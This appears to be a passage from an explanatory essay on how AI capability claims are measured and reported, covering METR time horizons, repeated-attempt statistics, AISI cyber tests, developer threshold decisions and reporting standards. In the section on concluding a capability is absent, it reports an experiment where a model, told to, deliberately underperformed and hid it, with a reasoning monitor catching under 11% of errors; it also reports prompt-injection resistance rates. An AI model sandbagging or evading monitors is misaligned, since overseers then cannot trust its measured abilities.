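A two-hour horizon might mean that the AI model always succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks and always fails on the other half (the all-or-nothing model), or that it has a 50% chance on each (the coin-flip model). According to METR, the truth lies in between. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

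That is much closer to the all-or-nothing pattern than the 50% figure suggests. If GPT-5 had a 0.5 probability of success on each of these tasks, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of them, but they did on about two thirds. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency in METR's data on 26 models. All the runs agreed for 83% of model-task pairs, while METR's curves would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Much of a task's difficulty for a particular model evidently depends on things other than its length.

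Longer tasks may show more variation. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that, of 19 software tasks METR expected to take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. "Opus 4.6 can do day-long software tasks" is therefore true of 14 of the 19 tasks if "can" means "sometimes does", but of only four if it means "reliably does", and we couldn't work out either number from the horizon alone.

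### Common misreadings

The hours in a model's time horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and the most common mistake is to read them as how long the model can work on its own. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon may never have spent two hours on a task.

Another mistake is to extend the number to all kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. The METR author puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

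An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do an employee's daily work. METR's test subjects had never seen the projects, so their times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than someone who knows the code. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result.

A task may also be too risky for a manager to delegate even if it is shorter than the horizon. On the curve above, GPT-5 has only a 66% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task, and the METR author notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

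Finally, the length of a task differs from the total amount of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Cotra, who works at METR, suspects that much of the work in long projects can be divided in the same way. A month's work on a shopping website splits fairly naturally into parts, whereas debugging one failing test is almost impossible to share between several people. If Cotra is right, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a large team.

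### Why nobody can yet measure a 99% horizon

The formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds, but this figure is unreliable because it depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve at a point where METR has little useful data.

To measure the 99% horizon directly, METR would need about 300 very different tasks of each length, according to its author's note. With fewer, even a perfect score would not give 95% confidence that the true success rate is above 99%. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% were broken, no model could score more than 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR adds that such tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to time people accurately.

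The trends at 50% and 80% are similar, so METR expects the 99% horizon to be growing in a similar way. Even if it is, a buyer who needs 99% reliability has to know how long that horizon is as well as its trend.

### How much the numbers depend on METR's choices

METR's own revision is a good test of how stable the horizons are. In January 2026 it added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed 53 and switched to different testing software. These are some of the 50% horizons before and after, in minutes:

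| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 snapshot | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 snapshot | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the old tasks, the later snapshot of GPT-4 seemed to have a horizon more than 50% longer than the earlier one. On the new tasks, the two horizons are practically equal. The new estimates mostly lie within the old confidence intervals, but those are very wide, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 20. Then in March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to another 20% (METR, 2026).

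Outside critics have found other sources of error. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the original test had only six samples between two and four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests, so a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training it for such contests. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

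*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The growth rate is therefore much better established than any one model's horizon, and a claim about what a particular model can do depends on its horizon.

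The choice of tasks probably matters more than any of this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from inside AI companies with horizons that others had extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, which would put their 50% horizon on this work at a few hours at most. Results also vary widely by task within the company. The agents completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running trained models. METR's horizons could be accurate for METR's tasks and still be a poor guide to OpenAI's, although Naam takes the gap as proof that the charts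 are wrong. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work.

### Should the success level be fixed?

Some critics object to comparing models with people at a fixed success rate at all. People fail too, and more often on longer tasks. Suppose that people and a model have these success rates:

| Length of task | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% | 85% |
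| 2 hours | 80% | 70% |
| 8 hours | 55% | 60% |
| 32 hours | 30% | 50% |

The model is worse than people on short tasks and better on long ones, though its 50% horizon of 32 hours sounds like the point where it stops keeping up with them. At a fixed level of 80%, its horizon would be less than two hours, which would not show its lead on the longest tasks. Critics would prefer to ask at which lengths the model does at least as well as people given the same task. A model that did so at every length would have no finite horizon on this definition, and the METR author sees a good argument that a fully general AI would have an infinite one.

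The objection seems right if the question is whether a model can replace people. The philosopher Toby Ord noticed in 2025 that the success rate of METR's human subjects seemed to fall more slowly with task length than that of AI agents, so the two curves may have different shapes. However, human success rates are hard to measure fairly. METR's subjects often failed for reasons that had little to do with the difficulty of the task, so METR ignored their failures when it calculated task lengths. And someone deciding whether to check a model's work needs to know how often the model fails, whether or not a person would have failed too.

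### Time horizons in November 2026

By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the best models could do nearly all of its tasks. It has since added harder ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. It also finds that models usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

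Models are also improving on tasks where success is hard to check, but less evenly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two examples of weak performance. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Either result would be hard to express as a time horizon.

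Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. At that rate, the claim "AI models can do software tasks that take a person a day" may be false when a researcher runs the test, true when the paper appears, and a considerable understatement by the time a regulator reads it.

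## What it takes to say that a model cannot do something

The claim "AI models can't do software tasks that take a person a day" is out of date, and it was hard to establish even when it was true. The evidence needed to support a negative claim depends on which reading of "can" the claim denies.

If "the model can do X" means that some attempt in some setting succeeds, then "the model can't do X" means that every attempt in every setting fails. One success is enough to establish the positive claim, but no number of failures establishes the negative one, because the next attempt might succeed or somebody might find a better prompt. Failures can be strong evidence for the negative claim if "can" instead means that the model succeeds reliably, say on at least 90% of attempts. A model with a 90% success rate would have less than a 0.2% chance of succeeding on five or fewer attempts out of ten.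 If a model succeeds on only five out of ten, we can therefore say that it can't do the task in this sense, even though it has done it five times.

| "The model can do X" means | Enough to establish it (at 95% confidence) | Enough to establish "the model can't do X" |
|---|---|---|
| Some attempt in some setting succeeds | One success | No finite number of failures |
| At least 90% of attempts in a stated setting succeed | 29 successes in a row | Five failures in ten attempts |
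| Every attempt in a stated setting succeeds | No finite number of successes | One failure |

Readers usually take "can't" in the strong sense of the top row. Kendrick reported that many people won't call a darts player unable to hit the bullseye if he hits it one time in ten. They would hardly expect a model that "can't" do a task to succeed half the time.

"The model can't do it reliably" is more careful, but it has two readings. On the weaker reading, "not" applies to "reliably", so the model doesn't succeed nearly every time, though it may succeed often. On the stronger reading, "reliably" applies to "not", so the model fails nearly every time. Of the four tasks from the start, with five attempts each, the weaker reading is true of B, C and D, where the model succeeded three times, once and never. The stronger reading is clearly true only of D. The weaker reading is more natural, and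 a journalist who shortens the sentence to "the model can't do it" turns it into a much bigger claim.

### Zero successes in n attempts

Repeated failures put an upper bound on how likely a model is to succeed, but they can't show that success is impossible. A model with success probability p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this equals 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A model with a higher p would have less than a 5% chance of failing every time.

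For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Attempts, all failed | 3/n | Exact upper bound | Expected successes in a million uses at the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 259,000 |
| 128 | 2.34% | 2.31% | 23,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% | 2,990 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 1 |

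With ten attempts, the approximation is noticeably too high, so testers should use the exact formula. The last column gives the highest number of successes that is still plausible given the failures, but the true number may be zero.

Wang and colleagues used the rule of three to set their threshold for incapability at a success rate of about 0.023, based on zero successes in 128 samples. They describe a model that fails despite exhaustive sampling as "fundamentally devoid" of the capability. The threshold may work well for tracking what a model gains from training, but a product that succeeded 23,000 times in a million uses would plainly have some ability. A tester would need about 58 million failures in a row to be 95% confident that the chance of even one success in a million uses is at most 5%.

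The bound also assumes that later uses resemble the test. Ten failures with one prompt give no bound for a different prompt, so the strength of a negative claim depends on how thoroughly the evaluators searched over settings.

### A simulated attack that a model could not complete

The UK's AISI tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed it in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that the model is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. Three successes are ample evidence for that claim if "capable" means that some attempt succeeds, but the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 7% to 65%.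 AISI did not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because its simulations have no active defenders.

The model did not complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the parts of the network that run ordinary office technology. The claim that Mythos Preview can't complete the second simulation held for about a month. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed it in three out of ten attempts, and the first simulation in six out of ten.

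AISI did not say how many attempts the model made in April, when it failed. If it also made ten then, the improvement could be partly luck. If two equally good versions made ten attempts each and succeeded three times in total, all three successes would come from the newer version about 10.5% of the time.

### Which "cannot" matters for which use

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt at some kind of task. If the task is harmful and an attacker can make 30 independent attempts, there is a 96% chance that at least one succeeds. If the task is processing invoices and a company gives the model 30 of them, the model gets about three right. "The model can't do this" is good advice for the company but could mislead a regulator, who needs "can't" to mean that even one success across all the attempts is unlikely. The company needs it to mean only that too many attempts will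 fail. If the claim is wrong, the company misses a chance to save money, while the regulator may leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, uses both kinds of measure. In one test, an automated attacker tries to talk the model into giving harmful help. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks, which is pass^n from the developer's point of view. For attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads, OpenAI reports an average per attempt, and the model resisted 99.79% of attempts. That average doesn't justify saying that attackers can't succeed, because if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

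The security company Irregular told OpenAI that the model solved nine of ten long hacking challenges at least once, with an average success rate of 59% across the set. The first figure matters more to someone assessing the danger, and the second to a security team that wants to use the model for its own testing.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

Developers can test a model on thousands of queries, but users may send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to use the test results to predict what will happen at the larger scale. Its method relies on each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to that query with a given behaviour.

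A test can be informative even if the behaviour never appears in it. A tester can calculate the probability of a particular text, however small, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives its tokens. The tester then fits an extreme-value distribution to the highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extrapolates to forecast the behaviour over a larger number of queries. Hydrologists use the same kind of distribution to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

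Suppose the highest elicitation probability is one in a billion among 100 queries, one in 100 million among 1,000, and one in 10 million among 10,000. If it keeps rising tenfold with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst of a billion queries will have a probability of about 1%. The rule of three can't estimate that worst-case probability. If the behaviour doesn't appear in 10,000 queries, the rule shows only that the average probability is probably below 0.03%.

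The extrapolation works only if the pattern continues and future queries resemble past ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* expresses the hope that queries will remain similar for many kinds of risk, so that developers can build their tests from earlier usage or a small trial release. It also suggests tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a sign of how close the model is to producing the behaviour. An attacker who deliberately writes unusual queries is harder to forecast. Developers can search for such queries themselves, but they then have to assume their search is as good as the attacker's.

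### How developers conclude that a capability is absent

OpenAI and Anthropic have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model crosses certain capability thresholds, so when they release a model, they have to decide which thresholds it has not crossed.

In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can give novices meaningful help with known threats. The stricter Critical threshold includes helping experts develop new ones. OpenAI's four tests for High cover problems in laboratory work, and most of the pass marks are set at the score of an 80th-percentile expert. OpenAI counts refusals as successes so that a model doesn't seem incapable just because it declines to answer. On one test, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% pass mark. Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treats it as High.

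The four tests for Critical, three of them new, ask the model to predict the results of laboratory experiments:

| What the model predicts | Threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells assemble | 0.60 | 0.528 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The results of a cell-entry experiment | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How viruses that infect bacteria evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

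These scores measure the accuracy of predictions, so 0.40 does not mean that the model succeeds 40% of the time. Because Astra missed all four thresholds, OpenAI concludes that it does not need to treat the model as Critical. That conclusion follows only if a model that could do the dangerous work would also pass the tests. OpenAI argues this for the protein test, saying that it is more constrained than open-ended design, so a low score may indicate limited ability at the harder work. But OpenAI also says that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what the model could do with better prompts, tools or training. Missing the thresholds in these tests therefore doesn't show that the model would still miss them with those improvements.

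A model might also fail on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge and hide it, Astra's accuracy fell from 85% to 69%, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that it deliberately underperformed on the real tests. But OpenAI says it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did so.

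Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, also has two biological and chemical thresholds. The lower one, CB-1, concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. One CB-1 test scores ten targets on five criteria each, and the model met all five criteria for only one target. Anthropic says that the models it tested are "not reliably successful at this task", which is most naturally read as allowing for some successes. The lowest level of concern requires success on all ten targets, so a model that succeeded on nine would still fall below it. The result matters little here because Anthropic doubts that the automatic grading reflects real-world success, plans to drop the test, and already treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities.

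A model crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight attempts at a test of biological prediction and design that 57 people had also taken, and compared its average score with theirs. The average was above the lower benchmark, the 75th percentile of human scores, but not above the higher one, the best human score. One of the eight attempts beat the best human at prediction. The average gives that attempt little weight, but the attempt might matter to a user who could tell which one was best.

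The model also exceeded the benchmark on the other CB-2 test, yet Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that it does not cross the threshold. Anthropic regards good scores as necessary but not sufficient for the capability, so low scores would have supported the claim that the model lacks it. When a model scores well, that claim depends on expert judgement instead. The experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 found that it made overoptimistic plans, rarely had new ideas and sometimes misreported the findings of papers.

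### "We cannot rule it out"

A developer can also put the burden of proof on the negative claim. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical threshold for hacking. That is a weaker claim than saying Astra had reached the threshold, but OpenAI still tightened its security and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

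By 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra does reach the threshold. Irregular had seen no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its tests, which ran without internet access. OpenAI's staff gave the model web access and up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the job), and it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and a hardened operating system. The two sets of tests used different targets as well as different settings, but anyone who had concluded from Irregular's result alone that Astra could not carry out such attacks would have been wrong.

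### What score would have changed the conclusion?

Critics have complained since at least 2025 that developers report strong scores and then say that the model lacks the dangerous capability, without explaining what result would have led them to the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this objection to Anthropic's next system card. Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not cross CB-2 and thinks that most such decisions are good, but calls them "a function of vibes" and wants to know how much higher the scores would have had to be to change the conclusion.

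OpenAI publishes a numerical threshold for each of its biology tests, though it calls these thresholds "indicative". It says that those for the three new Critical tests are difficult to set and that it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI is less explicit about AI research. Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days. OpenAI says that this is below its threshold for High, but its discussion of the result doesn't give the threshold, and its only explanation of why 78% falls short is that the model still can't solve all the problems.

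Anthropic in effect replies that short automated tests may miss both general improvements that make research more productive and the difficulties of using a model in a real laboratory. If so, no single score could settle the question. Mowshowitz is not convinced that judging each model as a modest improvement on the last will identify the one that makes the decisive step. Developers could answer much of the objection without relying on a single score by saying before the tests which findings, including expert opinions, would change their minds.

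Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's conclusion that its newest model has not crossed the threshold for automated research. For Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's reasons was that it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI now speeds up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. If the two figures measure the same thing, the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the model has crossed a threshold of two, so the conclusion depends on which side has the burden of proof.

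## How reports state capability claims

Critics sometimes ask developers what score would have changed their conclusions, and a reporting standard has included this since 2025. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers benchmark tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, what would prove their overall conclusion wrong, and whether they registered these criteria before testing.

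### What the guidance asks for

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies on a checklist for reporting tests of AI models. It covers the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of tasks and the scoring. Under the checklist, developers report scores with representative statistics such as the mean or maximum, a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. They may withhold details that could help an attacker, provided they show those details to an independent body and publish a statement from it. Outsiders can use the checklist to grade a developer's report, but the grade measures only disclosure, so a clear account of a poor test could get full marks.

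In January 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-2, voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmark tests in general. It lists the number of trials per test item among the settings that testers choose, and suggests that testers consider publishing item-level results alongside the overall score. It also recommends "qualified claims", which the trade publication ExecutiveGov describes as claims that don't overgeneralize. The comment period closed on 31 March. A NIST list of updates from early December shows no final version, but the list is incomplete and also omits the January draft.

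The *Best Practice* document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST's draft and is mainly for third-party evaluators. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it is the Network's first guidance of this kind and was completed in July 2026. It recommends that evaluators run several trials per item and record the model version, the company serving the model, the version of the test code and all the settings. The company matters because two companies may serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision.

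Together, the three documents ask for these details:

| What to state | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Which of the models sold under this name? |
| Prompts, tools, sampling settings and safeguards | The ordinary setup, or the best one anyone found? |
| The tasks, and what they are meant to measure | These tasks, or a whole kind of task? |
| Number of attempts, and how the tester combined them | Success on some attempt, on most or on all? |
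| Standard error or confidence interval | How far might the score move in another test? |
| Result for each task | Does the model fail the same tasks every time? |
| Result that would change the conclusion | How good is good enough? |

STREAM has no item for task-by-task results, and the Network tells evaluators to keep full logs but not necessarily to publish them. The Network also does not cover how to interpret results, so evaluators who follow its advice could still summarise a careful test as "the model can do it".

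### More tasks or more attempts?

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who studied agent reliability, says that single-run results "should not be presented as establishing reliable capability". It objects that NIST's draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It recommends making repeated attempts a basic requirement and having testers publish how much the results for each task vary between runs.

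The objection is a good one, because a tester who wants only a precise average has reason not to repeat problems. Suppose the tester of the calculus exam described earlier can run 500 attempts and wants to estimate accuracy on calculus problems in general. One attempt at each of 500 problems gives a 95% interval of ±4.3 percentage points, while five attempts at each of 100 problems give ±6.8. The first design is more precise, but it can't distinguish an all-or-nothing model from a coin-flip model.

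As a compromise, the tester could run the model once on 400 problems and then four more times on 25 of them, chosen at random, which also makes 500 attempts. Even if the tester calculates the average from first attempts alone, the interval widens only to ±4.8 points. On the 25 repeated problems, an all-or-nothing model would get the same result all five times on every problem, while a coin-flip model would do so on only one or two.

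Task-by-task results also make mistakes in the test easier to find. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer five times is scored as never solving the problem. Researchers at Princeton University found that such errors especially distort measures of an agent's confidence, since a confident, correct agent then looks overconfident. When they removed the airline tasks with known errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

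### Choosing the prompt on other tasks

A tester who tries many prompts on a set of tasks and reports the best score has shown that at least one prompt worked on those tasks. That prompt may have beaten the others partly by luck. To support the claim that it works on tasks of this kind, the tester has to try it on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

The Network calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests that evaluators split a benchmark into three parts: perhaps two to five tasks for exploring the model's behaviour, 70–80% of the tasks for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30%, which they have not looked at before, for calculating the reported score. They should also record the settings they rejected.

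Splitting a small benchmark makes the final score less precise. With one attempt at each of the calculus exam's 100 problems, the interval for similar problems was ±9.6 points. With only 25 problems left for the final test, it is ±19 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of tasks used for exploring and tuning usually matters more than their share. A tester with thousands of tasks can therefore keep most of them for the final score.

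### What published results leave out

Most published results lack details requested in these documents. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined several databases into a record of 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked the results for basic information needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, the token limit and the prompt template.

At least one of these basic details was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where developers and third parties had both reported on the same model and benchmark, developers had completed 0.0% of the fields and third parties 16.6%. Benchmark documentation was also thin, with a median of 10.7% of the fields completed.

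These figures may exaggerate how much developers conceal. The data on test runs come from Every Eval Ever, a community database, so a temperature setting that a developer gave only in a PDF could count as missing. But a reader who relies on leaderboards and databases won't see that PDF.

Few results are independently checked. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences may come from different prompts or token budgets, in which case each score would be correct for its own settings, but readers can't tell unless the reports state those settings.

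Evaluation Cards also places each score in a hierarchy with five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite that presents several of them together, the benchmark, a part of the benchmark, and the metric. For example, one claim is that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems. The score is accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and is equivalent to 497 correct answers. The hierarchy shows which tasks the claim covers, but readers still can't tell from the word "accuracy" whether the model had one attempt at each problem or several.

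### Grok 3 and the missing bar

A dispute in February 2025 concerned how many answers per question a model's score was based on. When xAI released Grok 3, it published a chart in which two Grok 3 models beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students. OpenAI employees pointed out that the Grok scores used "cons@64" (consensus at 64), a majority vote among 64 answers to each question. The chart gave no cons@64 score for o3-mini-high, which beat both Grok models when each model gave a single answer per question. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, though those compared OpenAI's own models.

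Voting can raise a model's score substantially. If a model gets a question right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer will nearly always win a vote among 64 answers. The question then adds 0.4 points to the expected single-answer score but almost a full point to the voted score. Voting is a legitimate method, since it needs no answer key and gives the user one final answer. But the claim "Grok 3 is better than o3-mini-high at this exam" was true when Grok 3 had 64 answers and o3-mini-high had one, and false when each had one. The chart gave no way to compare the models with 64 answers each.

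Other developers explained such differences in notes. Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the same month, gave three scores for the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified:

| Score | Attempts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 62.3% | One submission, no selection | All 500, with 11 that didn't run on Anthropic's systems counted as failures |
| 63.7% | One submission, no selection | The 489 that ran |
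| 70.3% | Several in parallel, with one selected | The 489 that ran |

For the highest score, Anthropic discarded attempts that broke the software's visible tests and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. It didn't use the hidden tests that determine success to make this choice, so a customer could in principle use the same method. But Anthropic gave the number of attempts in its note only as "multiple", so a customer couldn't work out the cost. In its tables for Gemini 2.5 that year, Google used the labels "single attempt" and "multiple attempts" and explained that the first excluded voting and parallel attempts.

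The longer system cards of 2026, such as those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1, sometimes report both the average result over several attempts and the best result.

### A form for a complete claim

A complete capability claim needs seven pieces of information:

1. **Model and date:** the exact version, and when the test took place.
2. **Setting:** the prompt, tools, sampling method and budget, and whether the tester chose them on other tasks.
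3. **Tasks:** how many the model attempted, including those it failed, and how the tester chose them.
4. **Attempts:** how many the model had at each task.
5. **Success rule:** what counts as success on one attempt and, if there were several, how the tester combined them.
6. **Measure:** the score, with an interval and a statement of whether the interval covers these tasks only or similar ones too.
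7. **Results by task:** at least the number of tasks that the model always, sometimes and never completed.

Three headlines that someone could write from results described earlier look rather different in this form:

| | "Claude Mythos Preview can hack company networks" | "Claude Opus 4.6 can do day-long software jobs" | "Kimi-K3 can do 94% of office tasks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and date | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Opus 4.6, 2026 | Kimi-K3, August 2026 |
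| Setting | Simulated network with no active defenders | METR's test environment | Simulated customers and staff, with tools to change company records |
| Tasks | One attack of 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for an expert | 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people over eight hours | 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance and staff support |
| Attempts at each | 10 | Usually 6 | 20 |
| Success rule | Completes all 32 steps | Passes automatic scoring | Leaves exactly the right records; 30 tasks also check the last message |
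| Measure and 95% interval | 30% of attempts (7% to 65%) | 50% time horizon of about 12 hours (5.3 to 66), from METR's full set of tasks | 57.4% of attempts (at most ±1 point for these tasks, ±4.3 for similar ones) |
| Results by task | Sometimes completed this attack; never completed a second one | 4 reliably, 10 sometimes, 5 never | 68 always, 408 sometimes, 31 never |

The widths of the intervals for Kimi-K3 are upper limits, calculated from its average score alone. The variance within tasks can't exceed 0.574 × 0.426, or about 0.245. Dividing this by the 10,140 attempts and taking the square root gives a standard error of about half a point. The calculation for similar tasks is the same, except that it divides by the 507 tasks instead.

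Filling in the form also exposes gaps between a headline and its evidence. The first headline is about company networks in general but rests on a single simulated one. The interval from 7% to 65% covers only further attempts at that simulation, and more attempts would not show how the model does against a network with defenders. In the second column, the time horizon comes from a much larger set of tasks than the 19 long ones. The row with four, ten and five tasks is more useful to someone who has a day-long job to delegate.

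The third headline counts every task that Kimi-K3 completed at least once. Kimi-K3 may well fail in use even on some of the 68 tasks it completed every time, because a model with a 95% chance of success on a task has about a 36% chance of completing it 20 times in a row.

### What a complete claim leaves open

A claim can have all seven parts and still name the wrong skill. "The model answered 90% of these questions correctly" may be precise and true, but if the questions are multiple choice, it does not follow that the model can plan laboratory work, which requires more than choosing from listed answers. OpenAI changed one such test, ProtocolQA, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for its report on the model o3, to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test but want developers to document them, because otherwise two quite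 different tests share a name.

The Network asks evaluators to define the skill before they test it and to explain why the tasks measure it. It also warns that automatic scoring can push them towards skills that are easy to score by computer. For example, a tester who wants to measure the quality of an essay's argument might end up measuring whether the essay contains certain facts, and no confidence interval would reveal the substitution.

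When a benchmark's tasks or answers were in a model's training data, the model's score may be right for the benchmark itself but too high for similar tasks. In the terms of NIST AI 800-3, this contamination biases the estimate of generalized accuracy but not of benchmark accuracy. More attempts at the same tasks make the biased estimate more precise but don't remove the bias.

Keeping the tasks secret helps. NIST withholds the test data in an evaluation programme it announced in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, but the programme has few datasets so far and NIST warns against reading too much into early results. Secrecy conflicts with the advice to publish results for each task, because publishing the tasks would spoil them for future tests. A tester can publish the results by task number, without the text. Readers could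 then see how consistent the model is, but not what the failed tasks have in common. STREAM's suggested arrangement for dangerous details, in which an independent body sees everything and publishes a statement, would also work here.

Most claims also omit cost, and none of STREAM's summary items covers it. Suppose two models have the same score, each succeeding on 60% of attempts at every task, but an attempt costs $1 with the first and $20 with the second. A user who can recognise a success could make three independent attempts with the first model for $3 and would succeed at least once 94% of the time. The user would do better with the first model, but could learn this only from a report that gave the cost per attempt. Testing also costs money, and the Network does not say which of its recommendations an evaluator with little money should follow first.

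Finally, most people will see only the headline. Reuel and colleagues offer separate displays for researchers and for other readers, which helps people who look up a result but not those who read about it in the news. A headline has no room for seven items, but it can usually fit a count and the number of tasks or attempts behind it. "Claude Mythos Preview completes simulated network attack in three of ten attempts" is hardly longer than the original. The other headlines could become "Claude Opus 4.6 reliably completes four of 19 day-long software tasks" and "Kimi-K3 gets 68 of 507 office tasks right every time in 20 attempts".
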